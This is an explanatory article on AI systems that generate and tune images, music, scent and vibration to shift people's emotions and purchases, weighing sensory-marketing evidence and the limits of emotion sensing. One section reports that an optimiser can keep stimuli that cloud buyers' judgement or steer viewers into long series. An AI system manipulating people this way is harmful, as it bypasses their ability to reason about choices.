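# AI systems that tune images, sound, smell and touch to change how people feel

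## What does it mean to optimise a stimulus for an emotional response?

Generative AI models, which produce new pictures, music, video or speech on request, can cheaply make hundreds of versions of the same thing. Software that records how people respond to each version can then keep the ones that produce the intended response and make more like them. Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds machines to detect, model or evoke emotion, have made systems of this kind for images and music, and advertising platforms run related ones. These systems act through non-verbal stimuli, which are things a person senses that do not depend on the meaning of words, such as a picture, a melody, a tone of voice, a smell or a vibration.

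A system might make several versions of a twenty-second video advert for coffee, all with the same script. One has slow piano and warm brown tones, and another has quick percussion, brighter colours and a cut every second. The system shows each version to part of the audience, records how many people watch to the end, drops the versions that do badly and builds the next batch from the rest. After a month, the advert may feel like a different one, even though its claims about the coffee haven't changed.

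Advertisers can already do some of this tuning through ordinary settings. TikTok's *About Automate Creative* describes one feature that replaces an advert's background music with another track from a commercial library, and another that inserts audio effects at "key selling points" in the first fifteen seconds. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* lists an option that adjusts an image's brightness and contrast when this is likely to improve performance, and another that generates several backgrounds for a product and delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to. Both companies describe the goal as better-performing adverts, and neither names a particular feeling as the goal.

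### The parts and the objective

Any system that optimises a stimulus for an emotional response has four parts. The first is a generator, which produces the stimuli. The second is a person who sees, hears, smells or feels them. The third is the response signal, which the system measures in that person and tries to raise. The fourth is an update rule, which determines what to present or make next from the measured responses.

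Optimising a stimulus for an emotional response means different things depending on how the system measures the response. The signal can be a bodily measurement such as skin conductance, a feeling that the person reports on a scale, or a choice such as a purchase, and raising one of these does not necessarily raise the others. Platforms mostly record engagement, meaning whether people watch, click, share or return. People watch an advert to the end because they enjoy it, because it unsettles them, or because they cannot find the skip button.

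In symbols, the system looks for

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} R(u), \qquad R(u) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid u\,]$$

Here $u$ is one complete stimulus, such as the coffee advert with a given tempo, palette and cutting rate. $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all stimuli the system may choose from, which for the advert is every version that keeps the script. $r$ is the response signal recorded on one showing. Because $r$ varies between people, and from day to day in the same person, the system tries to maximise the expected value $R(u)$, the average of $r$ over many showings of $u$. $\arg\max$ means "the $u$ for which $R(u)$ is largest", and $u^*$ is that stimulus.

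The objective is old. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using AI to generate video adverts for each viewer, gives nearly the same formula and points out that advertisers have so far solved only a small version of the problem. Professional video is expensive, so a platform picks the best from a short list of finished films. With a video generator, $\mathcal{U}$ grows from that short list to everything the model can produce.

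Nobody knows $R$ in advance. The direct way to learn about it is to show stimuli to people, but this is slow, so many systems use a reward model, which learns from past responses to score new outputs. The generator can then improve without waiting for an audience. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a reward model for music on public records of human preference, including votes between pairs of clips. Given a text prompt and a piece of audio, it predicts how much people will like the result. An optimiser that uses a reward model maximises the predicted response rather than the actual one, so it also favours outputs that the model overrates.

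### Four soundtracks, worked by hand

Suppose the coffee advert has four candidate soundtracks, and three people rate each version from 0 to 10 for how pleasant it made them feel. The numbers are invented.

| Soundtrack | Maria | Omar | June | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80 beats a minute, minor key, piano | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B: 80 beats a minute, major key, strings | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| C: 120 beats a minute, major key, piano | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
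| D: 120 beats a minute, minor key, strings | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With only three raters, the means are rough estimates of $R$. The selection step keeps B and C, and the variation step makes new soundtracks from them. Crossing C's tempo with B's strings gives E (120, major, strings), crossing B's tempo with C's piano gives F (80, major, piano), and randomly changing C's tempo gives G (140, major, piano). The next batch is C, E, F and G. If their mean ratings are 7, 8, 5 and 6, the batch average rises from 5 to 6.5, and E's 8 replaces C's 7 as the highest rating. The process then repeats.

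After one round, both surviving soundtracks are in a major key, so only a random change can reintroduce a minor key. If the best possible soundtrack is fast and in a minor key, the search may never find it.

The result suits Omar badly, because the system tunes for a population and he rates the winner, C, at 3. If the system had tuned to Omar alone, the same rule would have kept A and B, and the next batch would have been slow. Giving each person their favourite of the original four would raise the mean rating from 7 to about 8.7 without composing anything new.

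Both versions of the procedure have been built. *Interactive music composition driven by feature evolution* describes a system that plays one listener four melodies, collects ratings of their rhythm and tone, and uses those ratings to evolve the next four. DarwinTunes used ratings from a crowd. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), the program kept 100 eight-second loops of sound, collected ratings in batches of 20 on a five-point scale, and paired the ten best to breed 20 new loops. *Data from: Evolution of music by public choice* (2012) reports 6,931 raters and 2,513 generations. The loops began as noise and soon acquired pleasing chords and rhythms. Progress then slowed, mostly because new loops inherited their parents' good features less faithfully. In a separate test, listeners who did not know a loop's age preferred the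 more evolved ones. This is good evidence that selection alone can make loops more likeable, but liking a loop is different from a change in mood, and even more different from a decision to buy something.

Tuning a stimulus to each person may also make it more effective. *NeuroVolve* (2025) evolved images to maximise the predicted activity of chosen brain regions, and the best images differed from person to person. It scored the images by predicted brain activity rather than by people's reports of how they felt. Meta has offered a bundle of features that made several variations of an advert and showed each account the one it was most likely to respond to. It is now replacing the bundle with separate options.

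### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, the system uses measured responses to one stimulus to shape the next, as with the ratings above. In an open loop, someone picks a target emotion and the system makes a stimulus to fit it, but gets no feedback on what the audience then feels.

A system that targets an emotion needs a way to specify it. Most of these systems use two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes excitement as pleasant with high arousal, distress as unpleasant with high arousal, relaxation as pleasant with low arousal, and sluggishness as unpleasant with low arousal. *EmotiCrafter* (2025) lets users of an image generator set each scale from −3 to 3 alongside a text prompt.

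Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation*, built on those dials. Given the prompt "a sunny meadow", their system should return the same meadow at every setting and let light and colour carry the emotion. A fixed predictor looks at each finished image and estimates its valence $\hat v$ and arousal $\hat a$. The reward is minus the distance from the target $(v, a)$:

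$$R = -\sqrt{(\hat v - v)^2 + (\hat a - a)^2}$$

A perfect match scores 0. If the target is (3, 3) and the predictor outputs (0, −1), the reward is −5. The system is open-loop because the generator receives no feedback from viewers.

*AffectMachine-Pop* (Agres, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes retro-pop music to match given values of valence and arousal. Those values can be set beforehand or taken from the listener's emotional state in real time.

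Closed loops existed before today's generators. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) divides the "affective loop" into four phases: a game elicits an emotion, sensors record its signs, a model infers the emotion from them, and the game adapts. One of its examples is StartleMart, a game for people with post-traumatic stress disorder that is set in a supermarket. The game measures the player's stress through skin conductance and triggers war sounds, stressful social scenes and flashbacks accordingly. *MindMelody* (2026) estimates a listener's valence and arousal from EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, and adjusts the music as the estimates change.

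A feedback system can adjust a stimulus using a signal that carries little information about emotion. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a system that steers music using two electrodes on the forehead, but states that its data do not show successful emotion decoding. Such a system still adapts the music to whatever the electrodes pick up, whether or not that reflects emotion.

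### Choosing among outputs or changing the generator

The simplest way to raise $R$ is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the system draws $N$ outputs from an unchanged generator, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls this remarkably strong in practice, but notes that it may take a large $N$, because the score doesn't guide the model while it makes the image. On average, the best of $N$ independent draws scores higher than a share $N/(N+1)$ of what the generator usually makes, which is 80% for four draws and 99% for ninety-nine. It takes 69 draws to have an even chance of getting at least one output from the top 1%. Best-of-$N$ sampling can't find outputs that the generator never produces.

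The alternative is to change the generator's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it tends to make. Dang and colleagues do this with a small set of added weights. For each prompt and target emotion, the generator makes 24 images and a predictor scores them. The weights are then updated so that the generator is more likely to make images like those that scored above average and less likely to make images like the rest. The average error in valence was 1.13, compared with 1.51 for EmotiCrafter, though part of that improvement came from a stronger base model. The same predictor supplied the reward and measured the error, so these figures show that its scores moved closer to the targets, but not how viewers felt.

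Training on the emotion score alone also encouraged the generator to change what was in the scene. When the prompt asked for a misty autumn lake with "no people", at the most pleasant and most excited setting, the generator added a person and a boat. Dang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from a neutral version of the same scene.

One reward model can serve both approaches. Kim and colleagues used theirs, unchanged, to pick the best of $N$ clips and to retrain a music generator. The choice between the two approaches affects what an outside inspector needs to examine. Retraining affects every later output, including outputs for people who never gave feedback. When all the optimisation happens in selection, the generator shows no sign of it, so an inspector has to examine the scoring and the record of what the system presented to people.

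### No theory of emotion, and no intention

The update rule in the soundtrack example averaged three numbers and sorted the results, which did not depend on knowing why anyone likes a major key. It would have done the same if the columns had held seconds watched, and a soundtrack that made people uneasy but kept them watching would then have ranked first.

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the brain as a black box, an unknown function that takes in an image and gives back a response. The system shows some images, collects a score for each, fits a statistical model to predict the scores of unseen images, and adjusts the generator towards images with higher predicted scores. In one task the scores came from EEG. In another, ten participants rated how pleasant each image made them feel, from 0 to 1, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. Both tasks used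 the same basic procedure, which did not require an account of what makes a picture cheerful.

Optimising a stimulus also requires no wish to manipulate anyone. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a choice, though accounts of it differ. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. Intent also requires something that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves the objective. The sorting rule for soundtracks has no intent in this sense, and its designer may only want to sell coffee. Yet if a soundtrack that clouds people's judgement also raises the signal, the rule will keep it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender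 that steers people into a long series, where the time they have already spent keeps them watching. They add that the incentive depends on how much the system can influence people. If changing the stimulus barely affects anyone, the optimiser has little to exploit.

### The composer's objection

The aim of stirring emotion does not seem to be what makes these systems new. Film composers and art directors also set out to move people, choose a chord or a light for its effect, and watch how audiences react, all without asking anyone's permission for each choice. Audience selection does not replace the artist either. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* notes, in discussing DarwinTunes, that composers and musicians are responsible for much of how real music develops.

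AI systems differ from composers in how they do this work. A composer might try a dozen cues for a scene, but *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), which is mostly about advert text, describes variants as practically endless, so the hard part is choosing which to test. Feedback also arrives sooner. Xu and colleagues observe that audience data has traditionally informed only the next production, whereas in their proposal a viewer who swipes away early gets a faster, more informative advert next time. Their proposal also adapts to each viewer, while a composer writes one score for everybody in the cinema, including Omar. *AgenticGen* (2026) already reports live experiments on TikTok with generated video adverts optimised on business results.

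The composer also hears the music, and can reject a cue because it is tacky or makes a sad scene cruel, even if the test audience loved it. An update rule can't reject a cue for these reasons unless somebody has written them into $R$ or removed such cues from $\mathcal{U}$.

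## How strongly do music, scent, colour and touch affect buyers?

Since the early 1980s, researchers in sensory marketing have measured how much sights, sounds, smells and textures change what people feel and buy. They usually change one feature of a shop, then observe or question the customers. People chose the stimuli by hand, and most of the work predates generative AI, so it gives a rough idea of how much music or a scent can affect buyers without being tuned by a machine.

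### Averages from thirty years of shop experiments

*Calibrating 30 years of experimental research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) pooled 66 studies of music, scent and colour, with 15,621 participants. The music and scent experiments compared customers who were exposed to the music or scent with customers who were not. The colour experiments compared warm surroundings (red, orange or yellow) with cool ones (green, blue, violet or white).

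The pooled studies measured four outcomes. The first two, arousal and pleasure (which corresponds to valence), are feelings. The third, satisfaction, is a judgement about the shop. The fourth, "behavioural intentions", combines stated intentions to buy or come back with money that customers actually spent.

The effect size is a correlation, $r$, which would be 0 if the stimulus made no difference. By convention, .10 is small, .30 is medium and .50 is large. An asterisk marks averages that are not significantly different from zero.

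| Outcome | Music (present v absent) | Scent (present v absent) | Colour (warm v cool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | .042* | .079 | .157 |
| Pleasure | .098 | .093 | .031* |
| Satisfaction | .226 | .183 | −.254 |
| Behavioural intentions | .130 | .054 | −.057* |

In the scent column, the effect on satisfaction is more than three times the effect on intentions, so customers who rate a shop higher because it smells nice do not necessarily buy much more there. Warm colours excite people more than cool ones but satisfy them less, and their average effect on intentions is indistinguishable from zero. The arousal result is therefore not evidence that red increases sales.

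Colour had a larger effect on arousal online (.401) than in shops (.040), which would make it a much stronger tool for adverts on phone screens than on walls. But the online figure comes from only three effects and the shop figure from four, so the difference needs more experiments before anyone relies on it.

### One effect size in buyers per hundred

A correlation of .054 is hard to picture. To turn scent's effect on intentions into buyers, first convert it to $d$, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations:

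$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.108}{0.9985} \approx 0.108$$

Now suppose that shoppers' inclination to buy follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold buys. If 20 shoppers in 100 buy in the unscented shop, the threshold sits 0.842 standard deviations above the average. The scent moves the whole curve up by 0.108, so the share above the threshold becomes

$$1 - \Phi(0.842 - 0.108) \approx 0.23$$

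where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The scented shop gets 23 buyers per hundred instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval on the correlation, .013 to .094, corresponds to between 21 and 26 buyers. The same sum for music gives 28.

These numbers are probably too high, because the conversion counts every stated intention as a purchase and Roschk and colleagues had already adjusted the correlations upwards to correct for imprecise questionnaires. Still, three extra buyers per hundred would be valuable to a large chain, even though most shoppers' behaviour doesn't change.

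### Where the 23% for scent comes from

Roschk and Hosseinpour (2020), in *Pleasant Ambient Scents*, studied smell alone, using a much larger set of 671 effects. They found that a pleasant scent raised customers' responses, including moods, memories and evaluations as well as behaviour, by 3 to 15% on average. They estimated that it raised spending by 3% in average conditions and 23% in the most favourable ones. The effects came from 64 experiments, according to the study's press release, *Does Smell Sell?* (Weingarden, 2019). That is about ten per experiment, so many of them describe the same shoppers.

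Roschk and Hosseinpour's own summary, *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent*, describes both spending figures as predictions and adds that negative effects are also possible. The larger figure assumes favourable conditions, which include a single, familiar scent that suits the shop, a service rather than a product, and a mostly female clientele. Their example is lavender in a French florist's.

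The 23% is an extrapolation, which the analysis predicts for a shop where all the favourable conditions hold together. One experiment may have tested a well-matched scent on a mixed crowd, and another a blended scent in a hotel with mostly female guests. Combining their results assumes that each condition's advantage remains when the others are present. A condition can also look favourable partly by chance, which would make the combined prediction too high. The 3% requires much less extrapolation because it describes conditions near the middle of the data.

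Scent seems to affect customers more in services than in shops. *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 102 effects and found larger ones on thinking and behaviour in hospitality. The hospitality results also varied with the research design, sample and location, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from hospitality itself and how much from the way it is studied. In the 2017 data, the correlation between scent and intentions was .342 for services and .041 for shops, but the services figure was based on only two effects.

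Roschk and Hosseinpour recommend that firms run field tests before committing to a scent, partly because a scent can hurt the shop's business. A smell that improves memory can also make customers remember a long queue more clearly, and customers who linger take up space that others could use.

### Slow music in the supermarket

The best-known experiment in the field is about tempo. In 1982 Ronald Milliman, a marketing professor, reported on a nine-week test in a supermarket. *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior*, a review of eight studies, lists the three conditions as no music, slow music and fast music. When the music was slow, shoppers moved through the aisles more slowly and the shop took more money. RetailWire's *What's the ideal soundtrack for grocery shopping?* puts the gain at 38%, a figure the trade still quotes.

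The 38% figure comes from one store, not from "stores", as RetailWire reports. *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025) describes a comparison between slow and fast music, so the figure does not mean that a silent shop would gain 38% by playing slow music. Everybody in a shop hears the same music at the same time, so the number of shoppers overstates the amount of evidence. Nine weeks contain at most 63 trading days, split among three conditions, and a holiday or big promotion during one of them could distort the comparison.

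Later tests produced different results. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996) found no observable effect of tempo or volume on shoppers in another supermarket, though whether they liked the music did affect how long they stayed and how much they spent. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011) found that slow music raised sales in three department stores over four weeks, but that the effect depended on the musical mode and was stronger with sad music than with happy music. If that is right, tempo has no single effect for a system to learn, because the same slow tempo may raise sales in a minor key and do little in a major one.

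Krywuczky and colleagues then ran the largest test so far, in all 140 Dutch shops of a beauty chain. For six weeks in the spring of 2024, half the shops played slow playlists and half played fast ones. A music company designed the playlists to differ only in tempo, and the team balanced the two groups by shop type and the previous year's turnover. Slow music had no detectable effect on total turnover. The estimated effect was −7.3 units a week, with a standard error of 17.1 (the units are euros that the retailer rescaled for confidentiality).

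This null result is precise enough to rule out an effect anywhere near Milliman's 38%. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −41 to +26 units. In the chain's lowest-selling type of shop, the fitted weekly turnover with fast music is at least 196 units, so a 38% rise would be at least 74 units. The study can't rule out an effect of 5%.

The study did find one gain. Sales to members of the loyalty programme were 3.6 units higher with slow music ($p = 0.013$), a rise of roughly 3 to 4%. This fits the team's hypothesis that regular customers would respond more because they hear the music more often. But the result is fragile, because the team tested four outcomes and a strict correction for that many tests would require a $p$ below 0.0125. The team left out the results for two of the four, turnover per customer and new memberships, for lack of space.

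### French music and French wine

The wine experiment tested whether music can change which of two similar products people pick. Adrian North and colleagues at the University of Leicester set up a supermarket display of four French and four German wines, each group marked with its national flag. They matched the wines by price and dryness, and swapped their positions halfway through the two weeks so that neither country kept the better spot, the New York Times (1997) reported. The music came from a player on the top shelf of the display. *The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, 1999) says that French and German music played on alternate days. The French music included *La Marseillaise* on an accordion and the German music included an oompah band, according to RNZ's *How music can influence our purchasing habits*, which adds that the researchers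 posed as shoppers while they counted bottles.

The counts appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds*:

| Music | French bottles sold | German bottles sold | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

A swing of 48 percentage points is much larger than the averages in the meta-analyses, and unlike most of those, it comes from real purchases. But it rests on only 82 bottles and at most seven days of each kind of music. A single customer buying six bottles of German wine would have changed the result for French-music days considerably.

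The result also covers only people who bought a bottle, so it can show whether music affected their choice of wine but not whether it increased wine sales. There was no silent condition, so we can't separate a push towards French wine on French-music days from a push towards German wine on German-music days. The Decision Lab's *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%* gets the increase wrong in its title. Forty bottles is 333% of twelve, an increase of 233%, and the twelve were sold while German music played rather than in silence.

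About half the buyers, 44 people, answered a questionnaire, and they generally preferred French wine. So the German music was working against buyers' usual taste, at least on average. The Los Angeles Times compared the finding with subliminal advertising, but the comparison is poor because shoppers could hear the music. A shopper can still fail to connect the music with the wine they chose, and for someone worried about undue influence, that matters more than whether the shopper heard it.

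### Touch, and a buzz at the right moment

People value things more once they own them, and handling an object in a shop can produce some of the feeling of ownership, as a marketing researcher explains in The Conversation's *Consumers value a product viewed online more*. Touchscreens may produce a weaker version of that feeling. In *Computer Interfaces and the Direct Touch Effect* (2016), Shen, Zhang and Krishna argue that people can imagine handling a chocolate cake more easily when they touch a picture of it than when they click on the picture, and that this favours tempting products over sensible ones such as fruit salad.

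Phone vibrations can also affect what people buy. Hampton and Hildebrand (2020), in *Good Buzz, Bad Buzz*, varied how long a phone vibrated, measured how people perceived each vibration, and tested the effect on purchases in a realistic online shop. Vibrations of intermediate length felt rewarding and increased purchasing. Short ones felt neutral, and long ones felt like a punishment. In the shopping test, the phone vibrated when people added an item to their cart, according to the marketing guide *Add Vibrations to Product Selections* (2024).

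The following year, the same two researchers proposed an explanation in *Pavlov's Buzz?*. Phones vibrate when friends write, so over the years people come to find the vibration itself pleasant, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a sound that went with food. The researchers reported evidence for such conditioning and found larger effects in younger and more impulsive consumers. The marketing guide adds "a hit of dopamine", which is in neither of Hampton and Hildebrand's abstracts. The abstracts also don't include the number of participants or the size of the increase in purchasing, so the work supports the claim that a well-timed buzz can raise purchases but gives little indication of how much.

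Vibration can also make people less willing to spend. In *Haptic-payment*, Moe Manshad and Daniel Brannon added vibrations to mobile payment to restore some of the discomfort of handing over cash. A weak vibration lowered the amount people said they were willing to spend, compared with no vibration, and a stronger one had less effect. According to Kern (2022), in *Getting in Touch with Overspending Online*, the participants were students answering questions about a later shopping trip, so no money changed hands. The two projects differ in too many ways to contradict each other. A buzz might feel like a small reward when people choose a product but remind them of the bill when they pay.

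Vibrations can also affect people outside shops. In four studies reported in *Good Vibrations*, Hadi and Valenzuela found that people did better on a task when a related message came with a vibrating alert. They attribute this to a stronger sense that somebody is there. This explanation differs from reward, and would apply to a fitness app's reminder as much as to an advert.

### Five routes from a stimulus to a purchase

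Researchers have proposed several ways that music or scent could lead people to buy. These explanations imply different limits on what tuning could achieve, and only some of them involve emotion.

Most people think pleasant music makes shoppers spend more by improving their mood. If so, it should do little for people who are already cheerful. A researcher quoted by RetailWire gives this as the reason music helps less at weekends, and adds that it may even reduce buying then by adding to the stress of a busy shop.

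The 2017 averages allow a rough check on whether music and scent influence buyers through mood. If music affected intentions only through pleasure, its correlation with intentions would equal its correlation with pleasure (.098) multiplied by the correlation between pleasure and intentions. That product can't exceed .098, because no correlation exceeds 1, but the observed figure is .130. This suggests that music also affects intentions in some other way, though it is only weak evidence, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the figures come from partly different studies. Pleasure could in principle account for scent's whole effect on intentions if pleasure and intentions correlated at about .58. But Roschk and Hosseinpour concluded from their larger set that scent is more cognitive than affective, meaning that it affects what people think more than how they feel.

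A second route is memory, which researchers invoke mainly for smell. Smells evoke stronger emotional memories than sights or sounds do, which Roschk and colleagues attribute to a privileged link between the nerve that carries smells and the brain area responsible for emotional memory. These memories should differ a great deal between people. The scent of lavender might remind one customer of a grandmother's linen cupboard and another of a hospital. Roschk and Hosseinpour similarly distinguish familiar scents from merely popular ones, since familiarity includes the memories and emotions attached to a scent. Tuning a system to individuals would therefore help most with effects that depend on memory.

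The wine experiment suggests that music influences buyers through association. French music brings France to mind and makes the French bottle the obvious choice, even if the buyer feels no happier. Association should move people towards particular products and work best on those who are not thinking hard. In a study by North and others, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior*, students primed with music who had five seconds to name a price were willing to pay more than those who had a minute.

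Fit is the idea that a stimulus which suits its surroundings is easy to take in, while one that clashes is distracting. A good fit should improve how shoppers respond to the whole shop, not just one shelf. Fit is close to association, and studies often fail to separate the two. In a 1993 experiment by Areni and Kim, described by The Decision Lab, a wine cellar played either classical music or Top 40 hits. Customers did not buy significantly more bottles when classical music played, but they bought more expensive ones. The music may have brought luxury to mind, which would be association, or made expensive wine feel appropriate, which would be fit. Sales figures alone probably cannot show which explanation is right.

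The most mechanical way music can raise sales is by keeping shoppers in the store longer. Slow music slows people down, so they pass more shelves at leisure and buy more. This was the explanation for Milliman's result, and it is easy to test because it predicts longer visits and more items bought whatever the shopper's mood. The Dutch result doesn't fit this explanation well, because only loyal customers responded. They probably browse for longer already, so slowing them down further should have had less effect.

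To separate these routes, an experimenter would have to measure mood, time in the shop and product choice in the same customers, using a stimulus that affects each one differently. Sad, slow French music would work, because it should lower mood, lengthen the visit and steer customers towards French wine. Most experiments record one or two of these and infer the rest.

### Missing studies, small samples and imagined purchases

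Journals prefer positive results, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Of the 66 studies in the 2017 meta-analysis, 64 came from journals and two were unpublished. Roschk and colleagues checked for this bias with a "fail-safe N", the number of discarded null results needed to make an average statistically insignificant. For music and intentions it was 314, well above the recommended minimum of 105. For scent and intentions it was 129, just above the minimum of 115, and for scent and arousal it was 49, below the minimum of 80.

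This is a weak test. It assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, although some may have found that a scent drove people away. It also checks only whether an effect exists, not how large it is. If every published study of scent and intentions had an unpublished counterpart of the same size, and the unpublished studies averaged zero, the correlation would halve to .027. The scented shop in the worked example would then get between 21 and 22 buyers per hundred instead of 23.

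Small samples make this worse. The 21 effects of scent on intentions were each measured in about 250 people. With two equal groups, a result from a study of that size is statistically significant only if the observed $d$ is at least about 0.25, more than twice scent's average effect of 0.108. A study would need around 2,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. So a typical scent experiment would usually miss a true effect of average size, and would exaggerate it when it did find one. Some tests of tempo are even smaller. Krywuczky and colleagues list one from a restaurant with 62 customers and another with ten groups of diners.

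Researchers also leave out results within a study, and occasionally they say so. The Keller Center's *Are You on the Right Scent?* reports that when a service was scented over a long period, customers rated its quality, experience and value more highly, and these ratings stayed up for at least two weeks after the scent had gone. The same customers' satisfaction with the provider and attitude to the brand did not notably improve, but the researchers could not fit this into the full paper. Averaging only the study's published outcomes would therefore overstate the scent's effect.

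The gap between imagined and real purchases is harder to measure. Roschk and colleagues expected larger effects in made-up settings, such as a description or a mock shop, because nothing there distracts from the stimulus. They found no significant difference, and for music and intentions the effect was larger in real settings (.169 against .076). But studies in real settings don't always measure purchases, since a researcher can ask customers in a shop what they intend to buy. Because the category mixes intentions with spending, the comparison cannot show how many intentions turned into sales. The till data from the Dutch shops and the wine display are better evidence on that point. Their results differ on how much music matters, though one test varied the music's tempo and the other its nationality.

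For an optimiser, the spread of the results may matter more than the average. The 19 effects of music on intentions range from −.059 to .395, and chance accounts for only about half the variance, so some music, in some places, has more effect than other music. Roschk and colleagues could not work out how much of this variation comes from the music itself, because too few studies had compared one tempo, volume or level of complexity with another. Most had compared music with silence. A system that tunes a soundtrack already has music playing, so the relevant comparison is between the best version and an ordinary one. The Dutch experiment comes closest to making that comparison for tempo, and it found no detectable gain in total sales.

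## Can a machine tell what a person feels?

No instrument measures feelings directly, so a closed-loop system that aims to change them has to rely on a substitute measure, such as a rating, heart rate or a brain scan. The system then gets better at changing that measure. How much this changes the feeling depends on how closely the measure tracks it and on what else affects the measure.

### Seven signals

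| Signal | What it measures | How quickly | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What people say they feel | Seconds, with an interruption | Wording, politeness, memory |
| Facial expression | Movements of facial muscles | Under a second | Company, conversation, habit, culture |
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, which rises with arousal | Starts 1 to 3 seconds later | Heat, movement, a deep breath |
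| Heart rate | How fast the heart beats | A few seconds | Posture, breathing, exercise, caffeine |
| Pupil size | How wide the pupil opens | Up to about 2 seconds | Brightness, mental effort |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds | Blinks, jaw muscles, attention |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen in the brain | Peaks about 5 seconds later | Head movement, breathing |

Self-report is the only method in which people describe the feeling itself, and their answers depend on what they are asked. A listener can hear a song as sorrowful and feel comforted by it, so "How sad is this song?" and "How sad do you feel?" may get very different answers.

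Skin conductance follows arousal but carries almost no information about valence. It can rise with delight or with fright, so a system with no other signal can detect that a video stirs people up but not whether they like it. Slow signals such as this one also make it hard to tell which part of a stimulus caused the response. In a coffee advert with a cut every second, two or three more shots may go by before the skin responds to the first.

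### What a scowl is worth

A camera can watch a person's face continuously without anything being attached to them. However, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) concluded that software may detect a scowl well and still be unable to detect anger. The paper reviewed the evidence that facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, including whether people in a given emotional state usually make the expected face, whether they make it mainly in that state, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but Barrett puts the average at under 30% of the time. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.

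Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, and that 5% of viewers are angry at a given moment. These numbers are invented, apart from the rough 30%. The probability that a scowling viewer is angry is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.24$$

Three out of four scowls would come from people who aren't angry, even though anger makes a scowl six times as likely.

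Critics replied that six emotions and six stock faces are too crude a test. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues argued that people express many more states, often in blends, and use the voice and body as well as the face. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues ran a neural network on about six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar settings, such as weddings or fireworks, across the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary, but the researchers linked them to settings and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

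Barrett's critique is most damaging to systems meant to read one person's feelings. An advertiser choosing between two adverts shown to 10,000 people only needs amused people to smile somewhat more often than bored ones, because much of the individual variation averages out. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If people smile more in company, an advert that happens to run when families watch together will seem funnier than it is.

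Multimodal models, which take in images, sound and text together, have an advantage over software that analyses only a face because they can use context. A grimace, for example, means something different on a woman holding a trophy. These models can also match people on some tests of emotion recognition. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data*, Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 a test with 36 photographs of eyes, each with four possible descriptions. It scored 26 and 27 in two attempts, about the same as people usually score. But the photographs came from magazines, and the test's answers are based on what judges agreed the eyes expressed. Many emotion datasets have the same weakness, because outside observers supply the labels or actors pose the emotions. A newer model can score higher on them by agreeing more closely with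 observers, who can be wrong about what somebody feels.

### Two electrodes and an instruction to be sad

EEG doesn't rely on facial expressions, but it can fail too. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* reports an experiment at a Colombian university in which 22 volunteers tried to make themselves happy or sad while a program turned their EEG into music. They tried eight times each, for 30 seconds at a time, and many used memories of personal loss or achievement.

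The program relied on an old hypothesis that more activity in the left front of the brain goes with approach and pleasant feelings, and more in the right front with withdrawal and unpleasant ones. Alpha waves, which cycle 8 to 13 times a second, weaken where the brain is more active, so the program compared them at two electrodes on the forehead. It averaged its estimates of valence and arousal into a single score from 0 to 1, with happiness at the top and sadness at the bottom. Calm contentment and agitated distress would both score in the middle, but happiness and sadness should have been easy to separate.

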